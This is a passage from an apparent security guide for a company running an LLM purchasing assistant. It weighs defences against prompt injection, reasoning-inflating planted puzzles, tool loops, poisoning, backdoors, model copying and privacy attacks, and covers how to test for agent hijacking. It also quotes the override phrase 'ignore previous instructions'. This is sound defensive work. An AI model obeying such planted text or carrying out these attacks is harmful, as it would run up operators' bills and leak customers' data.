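The simplest way to exhaust a service is to flood it with requests. A limit on requests per minute stops a flood from one account but not a flood from thousands of accounts, and it doesn't account for the size of each request.

A single question can also require a very long input or output, and long outputs can delay other customers' requests. Limits on document and answer length stop the worst cases, and the operator can set them in ordinary code. They help against web pages as well as users, since the most common injections on the web are instructions to produce useless output, some of it long.

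### Planted puzzles that make a model think

Suppliers charge for a model's hidden reasoning tokens as output. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted difficult puzzles in text that a model retrieves. The wording led the model to solve the puzzle before answering the user's question normally, without mentioning the puzzle. If the user pays a flat subscription, the operator pays for the extra tokens.

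The attack works best with puzzles that have many small steps the model can check. Three models averaged about 21,000 reasoning tokens on a sudoku but only about 8,900 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Kumar and colleagues inserted one general-purpose puzzle into texts from two question sets, FreshQA and SQuAD. The last column estimates how much the cost of the whole request would rise, using an invented price ratio in which an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

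| Model and questions | Normal reasoning tokens | Under attack | Growth in reasoning | Growth in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, FreshQA (about 7,300 input tokens) | 570 | 7,150 | 13× | 4× |
| o1, SQuAD (about 160 input tokens) | 160 | 7,440 | 46× | 34× |
| GPT-5, FreshQA (about 7,500 input tokens) | 560 | 3,610 | 6× | 2.5× |
| GPT-5, SQuAD (about 160 input tokens) | 150 | 2,940 | 20× | 15× |

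The puzzle added roughly 7,000 tokens to o1's reasoning in both cases. The headline increase of 46 times comes from SQuAD, where the model had little to read and needed little reasoning. The bill for a service that already reads several long pages per question would rise by a smaller proportion. Wording tailored to each text was more effective and raised GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA to 15,500 tokens, almost 28 times the normal amount.

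Newer models are still vulnerable. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, produced 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Part of that rise may be because newer models reason longer about everything. The effect also depends on the software around the model. Planted puzzles in coding projects raised reasoning by 1.1 to 2.8 times in Claude Code, and by 10 to 13 times in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6.

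Three filters for prompt injection flagged none of the puzzles, which contain nothing harmful. Having another model rewrite the retrieved text worked better. Reasoning fell to half the normal amount for the general-purpose puzzle and rose to only 1.5 times normal for the tailored one, although accuracy dropped from 60% to 50% and 40% respectively. Kumar and colleagues call existing defences largely ineffective, but that seems too harsh a judgement of rewriting if the operator mainly wants to control costs.

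They also suggest setting the reasoning allowance from the user's question, before the model sees any untrusted text. This suits the example service well, because a reading model that only has to find a price and a delivery time on one page needs very little reasoning. The company can give it a small fixed allowance. A puzzle may use up that allowance and leave the page without an answer, but it can't affect the other pages.

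Kumar and colleagues describe a later attack, OTORA, which first makes an agent call tools unnecessarily and then lengthens its reasoning. The attacker has to refine it against the live agent, which takes more work than publishing a puzzle but lets the attacker adapt to the agent's limits.

### Tool loops and stolen keys

Tool calls can cost more than their number suggests because the model usually rereads everything it has gathered so far before choosing the next step. If each result adds *c* tokens, *n* calls require the model to read about

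*c* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens in total. Suppose a pump maker's page tells the assistant to check stock with 400 dealers and each reply adds 1,000 tokens. The model would read about 80 million tokens. If the software stopped it after 20 calls, it would read 210,000. Suppliers may charge less for text the model has read before, but the total still grows with the square of the number of calls.

Someone who steals the company's key to its model supplier can send requests directly to the supplier at the company's expense, bypassing the limits the company sets on its own customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that in March 2026, criminals compromised several popular software projects to steal passwords and keys. One was LiteLLM, which connects applications to many model suppliers, and Google warns that the attack could have exposed a considerable number of AI keys.

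The company should set a spending cap with the supplier, replace keys regularly and restrict each key to requests from its own servers where the supplier allows this. A single cap for the whole company would limit the bill from a stolen key, but a thief who reached the cap could cut off every service. Separate keys and caps for crawling, the help desk and customer questions would keep a stolen crawler key from stopping the other two.

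### The monthly bill under two kinds of limit

The figures in this calculation are invented. The company pays its supplier an average of €2 per million tokens. A normal question uses 10,000 tokens and costs the company €0.02. A question inflated thirtyfold uses 300,000 tokens and costs it €0.60. A customer pays €300 a month for an account that may send up to 1,000 questions a day, or 30,000 a month.

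Alternatively, the company could give each account a monthly budget of 300 million tokens, enough for the same 30,000 normal questions.

| Use of one account | Questions answered per month | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 6,000 | €120 |
| Request limit, all questions normal | 30,000 | €600 |
| Request limit, all questions inflated | 30,000 | €18,000 |
| Token budget, all questions inflated | 1,000 | €600 |

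With only a request limit, an attacker can run up an €18,000 bill on a €300 subscription. The token budget caps the cost at €600 whatever the attacker asks. The company should weight tokens by their actual price, since an attacker could otherwise use the whole budget on the most expensive kind.

If a monthly budget is the only limit, an attacker can deny service to an honest customer through a web page that inflates token use. Suppose a fifth of the ordinary customer's 6,000 questions retrieve a page with a planted puzzle. Those 1,200 questions would use 360 million tokens, which is more than the whole budget. The budget would limit the company's bill, but the assistant would stop working for that customer before the end of the month.

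A second budget for each question solves most of this problem. If the software stops work on any question at 50,000 tokens, five times the normal amount, the 1,200 affected questions use at most 60 million tokens and the other 4,800 use 48 million, which keeps the customer well within the monthly budget. Some of the 1,200 answers will be incomplete, so the assistant should say which pages it couldn't finish reading.

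Free trials need much smaller budgets. A thousand trial accounts with the full allowance could cost the company €600,000 a month, but with a €5 limit they could cost at most €5,000.

These measures do little to prevent copying. DeepSeek's alleged campaign against Claude involved about 150,000 exchanges. Someone with five accounts on the example service could ask that many normal questions in one month without exceeding any limit, for €1,500 in subscriptions. Nobody knows how many answers a usable copy of the assistant would require, but the budget would have to be far tighter to make copying slow, and would then obstruct ordinary customers.

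### Budgets, stops and caches in practice

Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends limiting how many requests one source can make in a given time. Attackers can evade such limits by spreading requests over more accounts, so the company should also set a limit for the whole service and alert staff when total spending rises suddenly.

Usage budgets most restrict honest customers whose workload is uneven. A purchasing department preparing an annual tender may need ten times its usual allowance for two weeks. The assistant can warn the customer well before the budget runs out and let an administrator buy more. Separate budgets for each user prevent one employee, or someone with a stolen login, from using up the whole account's allowance.

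The software that executes tool calls should enforce a hard limit on tool loops. It must count calls across the whole task, including any that one agent hands to another, or an attacker can reset the count by causing a handover. An attacker can also stay just below the limit on every question, which the token budget then has to catch. A customer who wants to compare 400 dealers will hit the limit too. The assistant can then estimate the cost and ask permission to continue, or run the job overnight in batches that don't reread earlier results.

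Caching means storing a result so that the next request for it takes almost no computation. If the service reads each supplier's page once, when it arrives, and stores the price and delivery time, a puzzle planted on the page adds computation to that one reading instead of to a new reading for every customer who asks about pumps. An attacker can get around a cache of answers by rewording the question each time. Customers may get an old price from the cache, so the company should set a short expiry time for prices and stock levels. The rule against sharing stored answers between customers applies here too, partly because response times can reveal what others have asked.

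### Finding copiers among heavy users

Identity checks make new accounts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes it says attackers exploited most often. Attackers respond by automating registration or buying access from a reseller who has already passed the checks. The example company can verify customers more easily than a consumer service can, because its customers are businesses with registration numbers and bank accounts. The checks will still delay small firms and buyers in countries with poor company registers.

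Most of the useful methods for detecting model copying compare accounts. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend looking for heavy use relative to the subscription price, new accounts that immediately reach their limits, and traffic on the scale of a large company. They also recommend that model suppliers, cloud platforms and resellers share these signals, because copiers spread their requests across several of these providers.

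Each of these signals also describes some honest customers. A new customer may upload its entire parts list on the first day, and an API client may send thousands of questions in the same format every night because a program writes them. Copiers can also start slowly and vary their prompts. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of relaying their own customers' live conversations to Claude and training on the replies. Such traffic would be even harder to deal with, because the questions look genuine when real people wrote them.

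The company should therefore respond to an alert by contacting the customer, not by automatically closing the account. It also has to limit what it stores for detection. Carlini and colleagues point out that catching an attacker who uses many accounts requires pooling users' queries, which creates a significant privacy risk. Because its customers ask about confidential tenders, the company could compare payment details, timing and the general form of questions before it compares the questions' content.

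Less detailed answers give a copier less to learn from, and the main example is hiding a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that new safeguards cut the success rate of attempts to recover hidden reasoning from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, in OpenAI's own test with adaptive attacks. But a copier can ask for a substitute, as in prompts Anthropic saw that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

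Hiding the reasoning takes away one way for honest customers to check the assistant's work. For purchasing questions, though, a source for each figure and the arithmetic behind a comparison are usually more useful than the reasoning. Hidden reasoning also makes planted puzzles harder to notice, so the company should record how many reasoning tokens each question uses, even if it can't read them.

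The US agencies go further and advise model companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. This would be a bad defence for the example service. An honest customer wrongly suspected of copying could order the wrong pump because of an altered answer, and the company would be responsible. The agencies also note that advanced copiers test answer quality to detect such measures.

### Watermarks and contract terms

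A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. If a rival's model shows the same pattern, the company has some evidence of where the rival's training data came from, though the watermark doesn't prevent copying. Rewriting the answers with another model, or mixing them with other data, weakens the pattern. Short factual answers are also hard to watermark, because there are few ways to write "six weeks". A company that rents its model may be unable to add a watermark, since the supplier controls how the model chooses its words.

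Invented facts are an older kind of marker, like the fictitious streets some mapmakers have added to catch copyists. A nonexistent pump supplier in the assistant's answers would be good evidence of copying if it appeared in a competitor's product, but it would also waste the time of any honest customer who tried to contact it. Unusual but accurate formatting or phrasing does less harm, though a copier can remove it more easily.

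Contract terms work best against customers the company can identify and sue. They have little effect on an anonymous network of fraudulent accounts, or on a firm in a country where a judgment would be hard to enforce. For the example company, the most likely copier is probably an API client that has a signed contract and a real address and knows the purchasing business well. A contractual ban on training competing models could deter such a client. The contract can also require API clients to give each of their users a separate identifier and to pay for use above the budget.

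Broad wording here would also hurt honest heavy users. A manufacturer may want to use several years of the assistant's comparisons to train a small internal model that sorts incoming offers, which takes no business from the company. The contract should forbid selling such a model as a competing service but permit internal uses like this one, if the main model's supplier lets the company grant that permission.

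## Choosing defences that cover several threats

A small company can't afford a separate defence for each threat. It can save money by choosing defences that each reduce several losses, as long as they don't undermine each other. A contract clause against copying, for example, doesn't protect against the other threats.

### Ten defences against the six threats

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on systems built around language models and links each recommended defence to the attacks it weakens and the development stage where it belongs. The two tables below are a smaller map for the example service. "Prevents" means the attack can't succeed by that route, "limits" means it succeeds less often or does less harm, and "detects" means the defence can raise an alarm. A dash means the defence has no effect because it acts on something the attack doesn't depend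 on.

| Defence | Prompt injection | Data poisoning | Resource exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits: the model that reads pages has no tools | Limits: web text can't write to memory | Limits: a page can't start new searches |
| Egress control | Limits: stolen text can't reach a stranger | – | Limits: a page can't add addresses to fetch |
| Access checks before retrieval | Limits: a hijacked session reaches one customer's files | Limits: one customer's uploads can't change another's answers | – |
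| Data minimisation | Limits: there is less to steal | Limits: articles by staff replace raw tickets in training | – |
| Provenance and source tiers | Limits: other controls can tell which text is a stranger's | Limits: doubtful sources count for less, and deletion is quick | – |
| Metering | – | – | Limits: budgets cap the bill |
| Injection filter | Detects familiar commands | – | Detects commands to produce rubbish, but not puzzles |
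| Voting over isolated passages | Limits: one page controls one vote | Prevents, while honest pages outvote planted ones | – |
| Differential privacy in training | – | Limits the effect of a few planted tickets | – |
| Logs compared across accounts | Detects repeated failed tool calls | Limits: the company can warn customers who got a false answer | Detects sudden spending |

| Defence | Inversion | Membership inference | Data extraction | Model extraction |
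|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits: fewer programs can read the embeddings | – | Limits: the model that reads pages never sees contracts | – |
| Egress control | – | – | Limits leaks through tools, but not through answers | – |
| Access checks before retrieval | – | Prevents tests on other customers' documents | Prevents retrieval of other customers' documents | – |
| Data minimisation | Prevents, for text the company never stores | Prevents, for text the company never stores | Prevents, for text the company never stores | Limits: the API returns no scores or embeddings |
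| Provenance and source tiers | – | – | – | – |
| Metering | Limits attacks that need many outputs | Limits tests that need many questions | Limits long recitations | Limits copying from a few accounts |
| Injection filter | – | – | Detects crude requests | – |
| Voting over isolated passages | – | – | – | – |
| Differential privacy in training | Limits, for training data only | Limits, for training data only | Limits, for training data only | – |
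| Logs compared across accounts | Detects unusual reads of the index | Detects some series of similar questions | Detects repeated verbatim matches | Detects accounts that act together |

Least privilege and egress control restrict what a model can do after it follows injected instructions, so they limit the damage from injection, including leaks. They help little when an ordinary answer leaks the information. For example, a pump maker could extract details of a competitor's quotation by asking the assistant yes-or-no questions, without the assistant using any tool.

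Provenance labels defend against both kinds of planted text. If a passage is labelled "public, written by the site's owner", the service can give less weight to its claims about a competitor and refuse to send email to an address in the passage. The label does not protect customers' privacy.

Metering works against attacks that need a lot of requests, such as copying, exhaustion and some privacy attacks. In the book experiments, the attacker needed 5,179 variations of the prompt before GPT-4.1 began to recite. A limit of 1,000 requests a day would have delayed that attacker until the sixth day. The same limit has no effect on a membership test that needs five requests.

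Data minimisation is the only defence in the tables that works against every privacy attack, including those not yet discovered, because an attacker can't recover a price the company never stored. But the assistant needs the exact text of contracts and price lists, so the company can fully minimise only tickets, logs and old documents.

Nothing in the last column prevents model extraction, because the company sells the same answers a copier needs, so some loss from copying will remain whatever defences the company builds.

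### What injection filters leave uncovered

Companies often buy an injection filter first, but even a good one leaves most of the threats in the tables uncovered, as the dashes in its row show. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) combined a filter on users' questions, rules that rank retrieved text below the operator's instructions, and a check on the finished answer. In their tests on three models, the share of successful attacks fell from 71.4% to 11.3%.

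The study counted an attack as successful if the model abandoned its instructions, leaked confidential text or produced forbidden output. It leaves out poisoned training data, and its three criteria don't cover a customer who trains a copy of the model on its normal answers or a web page that contains a difficult but harmless puzzle. A false delivery time would probably pass all three layers too.

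The framework also flagged 4.8% of harmless samples. At that rate, a customer of the example service who asks 6,000 questions a month would have 288 flagged by mistake. The median delay was only 61 milliseconds, so the false alarms matter much more than the delay.

### How a defence against one risk can raise another

Defences that change a model's training can affect more threats than the tables show in their rows. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys research on these side effects and proposes an explanation based on overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. It memorises a record when its behaviour on that record depends on having trained on it.

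One method for predicting a defence's side effects is to find a factor that the defence changes and an attack exploits. One such factor is the difference in a model's behaviour on records inside and outside its training set. Membership inference works better when this difference is larger. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it, increases the difference and so should make membership inference easier, as experiments have found. Differential privacy reduces the difference, so it should make membership inference harder. When several factors lead to conflicting predictions, an expert has to decide which one matters most.

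The table gives the survey's findings that bear most on the six threats.

| Defence | Risk it reduces | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Inputs that make a classifier err | Easier membership inference, reconstruction and copying |
| Removing outliers from training data | Poisoning | Easier membership inference on some of the remaining records |
| Watermarking with planted examples | Undetected copying | Works only if the model is open to poisoning |
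| Explanations of each prediction | Hidden bias | Easier membership inference, reconstruction and copying |

The second row is the least obvious. Removing outliers can shift the privacy risk to other records. Models tend to memorise unusual records, and when researchers removed these and retrained, the model memorised others that it had previously treated as ordinary. If the example company deletes its strangest tickets as possible poison, the retrained model may memorise the next strangest instead.

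Duddu and colleagues tested two new predictions on small classifiers trained on census data. Both held, but the prediction that fairness training makes inputs harder to reconstruct held only when the model used ten attributes of each person, not twenty or thirty. The method also matched most of the surveyed results, though this is weaker evidence because the framework came from the same literature. For some pairs, including differential privacy and poisoning, there were too few shared factors to make a confident prediction.

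Nearly all of this work concerns classifiers. The survey has only a short passage on models that generate text, which lists training set size and model size as relevant factors. Adversarial training on images also differs from teaching a language model to ignore injections. The example company would have little reason to expect more leakage of customers' tickets if it trained its small model on invented injections and no tickets, but the warning would probably apply if it mixed tickets into the training data and repeated them many times. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing such side effects, notes that a comprehensive evaluation is still missing.

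### Side effects in language models

*One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) measured side effects in language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The study compared 32 models that developers had modified for safety, fairness or privacy with the unmodified versions, looking only at risks the modification wasn't meant to change. Of 166 comparisons, 128 showed a statistically significant change, and the risk increased in 83 of those. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results at the study's 5% threshold.

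A significant result here means that the change was larger than the variation between five runs of the same two models. It doesn't show that another round of training would produce the same change. The direction of the change also depended on the model. One safety method moved a small Llama model's judgements about privacy 28% further from people's, but moved a larger Llama model's judgements 9% closer.

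The side effects were easy to miss. After one Mistral model had unlearned harmful answers, it refused direct requests for private information exactly as often as before, but Meng and colleagues' attempts to extract email addresses from its training data succeeded 60% more often. A Llama 2 model trained with differential privacy at *ε* = 8 complied with 17% more requests for help with illegal acts.

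The study didn't test injection, poisoning, copying or exhaustion, and it excluded filters and other controls outside the model. It is mainly useful as a warning that whenever the example company retrains its small model to fix one problem, the company should repeat its tests for the others.

### Predicting whether two defences conflict

A company that wants two defences has to know whether the second will weaken the first. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, found two common causes of conflict. The later defence may remove a weakness that the earlier one relies on, or it may overwrite the earlier one's changes. They turned these causes into a short procedure:

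1. If both defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training), check whether the later one changes the whole model or dataset. If it does, it will probably overwrite the earlier defence. If it changes only a few records or outputs, or nothing, the two are compatible.
2. If they act at different stages, check whether the earlier defence relies on a weakness that the later one reduces. If it does, they conflict.

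A watermark made of planted training examples is an instance of the second case. The watermark works because the model memorises those examples, and differential privacy reduces memorisation.

The procedure had a balanced accuracy of 90% on eight combinations from earlier studies, compared with 40% for a simpler rule that accepts any two defences from different stages. On 30 previously untested combinations, the figures were 86% and 36%. The second result is better evidence, because the researchers had refined the procedure using earlier studies. All the new tests used image classifiers, and the procedure does not account for any loss of accuracy from adding a defence.

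The two questions still help with the example service. Suppose the company trains its small model to forget a customer's tickets and then trains it again to resist injections. The second round changes the whole model and could undo the first, so the company should instead delete the tickets and retrain the model without them. Access checks, egress rules and budgets don't change the model, so they can't undo its training. This is another reason to prefer them, though they can conflict in other ways.

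### Differential privacy against poisoning

Differential privacy limits the effect of any single record, so it should also limit the effect of a poisoned one. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved that it does in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, but they also proved that the protection weakens quickly as the attacker poisons more records.

The proof changes one record at a time. Each change can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^*ε*, so *k* changes can multiply it by at most *e*^(*kε*). The table shows this factor for one, ten and 250 planted tickets. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor.

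| *ε* per ticket | 1 planted ticket | 10 planted tickets | 250 planted tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 72 billion |
| 2 | 7.4 | 485 million | About 10²¹⁷ |

Suppose that without any planted tickets, one training run in a million would produce a model that recommends the attacker's pump. With *ε* = 2, one planted ticket can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million. Ten planted tickets raise the limit above 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. To keep the limit at 12 in a million with 250 planted tickets, the company would need *ε* = 0.01, and with that much noise the model would probably learn very little from its tickets.

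Real training usually also has the small allowance *δ*, which grows too. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) uses the general form for *k* records, in which *δ* becomes

*δ* · (*e*^(*kε*) − 1) / (*e*^*ε* − 1).

With *ε* = 2 and a *δ* of one in ten billion, ten planted records raise the allowance to about 0.8%. That is thousands of times the original one-in-a-million chance, so *δ* alone would make the guarantee useless against a rare backdoor.

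An attack can still fail when the guarantee against it is weak. When Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of differentially private model, they had to poison more data than the theory required. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a likely reason. Poisoned records tend to push the model harder than clean ones and in a different direction. Private training shrinks any push above a fixed size, and its noise hides some of the difference in direction.

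Researchers disagree about how much differential privacy itself protects against poisoning. The 2023 survey by Duddu and colleagues cites evidence that the improvement comes from particular training settings and calls for more investigation. The 2024 paper by Duddu and colleagues treats differential privacy and poisoning defences as compatible, because private training reduces the influence of outliers. Both can be right if the shrinking step accounts for most of the improvement, since a developer could then use that step without adding enough noise for a useful privacy guarantee.

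The company could strengthen the guarantee by treating all of a customer's tickets as one record. Under the cap of 20 tickets per customer, 250 planted tickets would count as 13 records, and with *ε* = 0.1 per customer the factor would be *e*^1.3, or about 3.7, instead of 72 billion. But this requires more noise, whereas the cap and checks on new accounts already help limit how many tickets an attacker can plant without adding any noise.

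### Poisoning that exposes private records

Poisoning can also strengthen privacy attacks. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) planted records in a training set to learn about other people's records in the same set.

The attacker plants data so that the model's output depends as much as possible on whether the target record is in the training set. Copies alone wouldn't work, because the model would memorise them whether or not the original was there. Suppose a classifier labels an item by a majority vote of the five most similar training records. The attacker plants four copies of the target, two with the right label and two with a wrong one, and adds a nearly identical item with the wrong label. If the original is in the training set, the five closest records are the original and the four copies, and the classifier returns the right label by three votes to two. If it isn't,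 the nearly identical item takes the fifth place and the classifier returns the wrong label. The attacker can therefore learn whether the record was in the training set from a single query.

The same idea works on neural networks, though less neatly. Tramèr and colleagues planted eight images in a standard set of small photographs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their membership test then identified 59% of members, compared with 7% without poisoning. If 1% of the candidates are members, this raises the chance that a positive result is right from 41% to 86%. In a language model, 64 planted sentences reduced the typical number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230.

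These models were small, and the attacker knew what kind of secret to look for. But the example company's help desk gives outsiders both abilities the attack needs, since anyone with an account can file tickets and then question the model trained on them. A supplier with an account could file tickets about a competitor's suspected complaint and test for the complaint after the next round of training. Poisoning had the most effect on the records that were originally safest, so a low score in a test without poisoning doesn't show that a ticket is safe.

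Differential privacy is more useful against this attack than against poisoning itself, because its guarantee for an honest customer's ticket holds whatever the other records contain, even if an attacker planted some of them. Training on help articles instead of tickets is an easier way to remove the opportunity, because neither the attacker's tickets nor the competitor's then go directly into training.

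### Conflicts in the running service

Full logs help defend against almost every threat, but they also create a new store of private data. A log of every question, retrieved passage and answer puts the most sensitive parts of every customer's documents in one place, so an intruder who copies it doesn't have to get past the separate indexes.

The company can keep the full text for 30 days and only passage identifiers for a year. In the earlier example, a false recall notice stayed in the index for 40 days. The identifiers would still show which customers received it during the first 10 days, though the company could no longer see what they had asked. The log needs the same separation between customers as the index, because even a list of identifiers for passages about shipyard pumps suggests what a customer is planning to buy.

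An attacker can also turn a filter against honest users. Suppose the company removes any page that contains an obvious injection. A pump maker could post a review containing "ignore previous instructions" on a competitor's product page, and the competitor would disappear from the assistant's comparisons. The company can prevent this by recording who wrote each passage and removing only the review. It should also have someone check whenever a filter removes most of a known supplier's pages.

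Shared caches can leak information through timing. If an unusual question about a discontinued seal gets an instant answer, somebody else has probably asked it recently. This is another reason to keep stored answers separate for each customer, though separate caches save less computation. Customers can safely share the cache of prices and delivery times from public pages if the service fills it as the crawler fetches each page, because its contents then don't depend on what anyone has asked.

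Several defences also need customers' attention. The assistant may ask a purchasing manager to approve an email recipient, a memory note, a search term and a large job on the same afternoon, so the company should limit the total number of approval requests a customer sees.

### Choosing by cost and residual risk

The company can now compare defences by how much expected loss they remove. Let *L*ᵢ be the yearly expected loss from threat *i*, and let *s*ᵢⱼ be the share of that loss that remains after adding defence *j*. If the defences fail independently, the residual risk is

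*R* = Σᵢ *L*ᵢ · Πⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ.

Two defences that each leave half of a loss would together leave a quarter. The losses estimated earlier for the example service total €578,000 a year. The costs and shares in this table are invented. Each defence affects only the threats listed beside it.

| Defence | Cost per year (€) | Share of the loss that remains | Loss avoided per euro if built first (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
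| Injection filter | 10,000 | Prompt injection 30% | 16.8 |
| Customer approval of new recipients | 20,000 | Prompt injection 25% | 9.0 |
| Separate planning and reading models | 40,000 | Prompt injection 10% | 5.4 |
| Token budgets and call limits | 10,000 | Resource exhaustion 20%, model extraction 90% | 5.2 |
| Help articles in place of tickets | 5,000 | Data extraction 80%, membership inference 60% | 4.8 |
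| Separate customer indexes | 25,000 | Data extraction 30%, membership inference 30% | 3.1 |
| Provenance and source tiers | 30,000 | Data poisoning 40% | 2.4 |
| Differential privacy | 40,000 | Data extraction 95%, membership inference 80% | 0.2 |

The company should pick the defence with the largest saving per euro, recalculate the savings from the others, and repeat until no remaining defence saves more than it costs. It needs to recalculate, rather than work down the last column, because each choice changes the value of the others. For example, once the filter has reduced the loss from injection to €72,000, approval of recipients saves €54,000 instead of €180,000.

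This gives the filter, token budgets, help articles, approval of recipients, separate indexes and provenance, in that order. Together they cost €100,000 a year and reduce the expected loss to €147,800. Separate planning and reading models would save only another €16,200, less than half their cost.

### When defences fail together

This result depends on the filter and the approval step failing independently. That may be roughly true of untargeted attacks. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the best single-layer defence let through about 54% of the attacks that had succeeded without any defence. Their three layers together let through about 16%, which is roughly what would be expected from three independent layers that each let through 54%.

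A determined supplier, however, will rewrite its instruction until it looks enough like a routine business note to pass the filter. This also helps the supplier get past the approval step, because the resulting email looks routine too and the customer is likely to approve it without thinking.

Suppose a fifth of the expected loss from injection comes from suppliers who always get past both. To keep the overall figures in the table the same, the filter must leave 12.5% of the loss from everyone else, and approval 6.25%. Together they then leave

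0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.0625 = 0.206,

or about 21% of the loss, instead of the 7.5% that the independent calculation gives. The remaining loss from injection is €49,500 a year instead of €18,000.

Each defence performs exactly as well as before in a test on its own, but the best selection changes:

| Step | Independent failures | Saved per euro (€) | Filter and approval fail together | Saved per euro (€) |
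|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Injection filter | 16.8 | Injection filter | 16.8 |
| 2 | Token budgets | 5.2 | Token budgets | 5.2 |
| 3 | Help articles | 4.8 | Help articles | 4.8 |
| 4 | Approval of recipients | 2.7 | Separate customer indexes | 2.4 |
| 5 | Separate customer indexes | 2.4 | Provenance | 2.4 |
| 6 | Provenance | 2.4 | Separate planning and reading | 1.6 |

The company replaces approval with separate planning and reading models because they don't depend on anyone recognising a suspicious text. The new selection costs €120,000 a year and leaves an expected loss of €137,000. Keeping the original selection would make the combined cost and expected loss about €22,000 a year higher.

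Picking one defence at a time can miss a good combination, though in both cases here it finds the cheapest one. Eight candidates give only 256 combinations, so a short program can check them all. The invented shares of loss that each defence leaves are a much larger source of error. If the filter left 80% of the loss instead of 30%, which is plausible against suppliers who adapt, separating planning from reading would become the best choice against injection even if the defences failed independently.

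Poisoning (€48,000) and model extraction (€36,000) make up 61% of the remaining loss. Another injection defence could save at most €7,200, so the company should spend any further money on checking supplier claims and on contracts with API clients.

### An order of building

The order of savings isn't quite the order in which to build, because some defences are cheap at the start and expensive to add later. For a new service like the example, a sensible order is:

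1. Decide what not to store. Staff write help articles before the first training run, since removing tickets from a trained model means retraining it.
2. Create a separate index for each customer before anyone uploads a document. Sorting mixed documents later is slow, and one mistake exposes a customer's files.
3. Set spending caps, token budgets and call limits. They need only ordinary code, and a runaway bill can arrive in the first week.
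4. Record provenance from the first crawl. The company can't reliably find out a year later who could have edited a page on the day it fetched it.
5. Launch without email. The company adds it only after it has separated planning from reading and written the rules on recipients into code.
6. Add the injection filter when email starts. Until then, the filter has much less to protect, and the company can replace it easily as attacks change.
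7. Compare logs across accounts once there is enough normal traffic to compare with. The company sets the deletion dates before it starts collecting.

Differential privacy isn't on the list because, at these invented figures, it costs more than it saves.

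## Testing the defences and watching the service

The order in which the example company builds its defences depends on guesses about how much loss will remain with each one in place. The company can replace some of those guesses with test results before launch, and correct others by monitoring the service once customers use it.

### From a threat to a test

To turn a threat into a test, the company has to decide who the attacker is, what the attacker can write or ask, what counts as success, and how many attempts the attacker gets. For the pump maker that wants a customer's contract price, it could decide as follows (the numbers are invented):

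| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A supplier with one ordinary account and no access to the company's code |
| What it can write or ask | Any text on its own site, and up to 1,000 questions a day |
| Success | The price reaches a mailbox or website outside the customer's firm |
| Attempts | 100 versions of the page |

Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's parameters, attackers who see its probability scores, and attackers who see only the text it produces. The pump maker sees only text, but the company should still tell its testers which defences it uses, because a supplier could learn that from a former employee.

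The test runs on a staging copy of the service, with invented customers and a mail server that stores messages instead of sending them. Testers put the page on a test site and let the crawler fetch it, so the test also covers text extraction and retrieval.

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test of this kind on a home system. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections with six hidden instructions, then asked the system about the bins. Two instructions never reached a model because the text extractor dropped the HTML comment and image description that contained them. The agents reported the other four as untrusted text and answered correctly. Saxton checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none. A test of one page with one set of wordings is weak evidence of safety, but checking what changed in the system is more reliable than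 reading the agent's answer.

### Obedience and harm

A model can obey an injected instruction without causing harm if something else blocks the action. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, put a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, behind ordinary code that allowed only the actions each task needed. The model proposed the attacker's action in 84% of 156 attack runs, but the code let only 8% through. All of those came from one task, in which the attacker wanted a false statement in a report that the agent had permission to write. Testing only whether the model obeyed would have missed both how well the code worked and where it failed.

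The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that averages can also hide differences in harm. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes five attacks that succeeded 57% of the time on average. One sent a harmless email, while another emailed out the user's largest files, deleted them and demanded a ransom. The company should report each attack separately and measure harm in the units its ranking uses, such as documents sent or euros spent.

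Measuring harm requires checking the details of each action. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, scored the same 258 attack runs in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's chosen tool counted, but 1.2% when the tool also had to receive the attacker's arguments, such as the recipient's address. On the example service, a normal request for a quotation and a stolen price list both leave through the email tool, so counting uses of that tool would not distinguish them.

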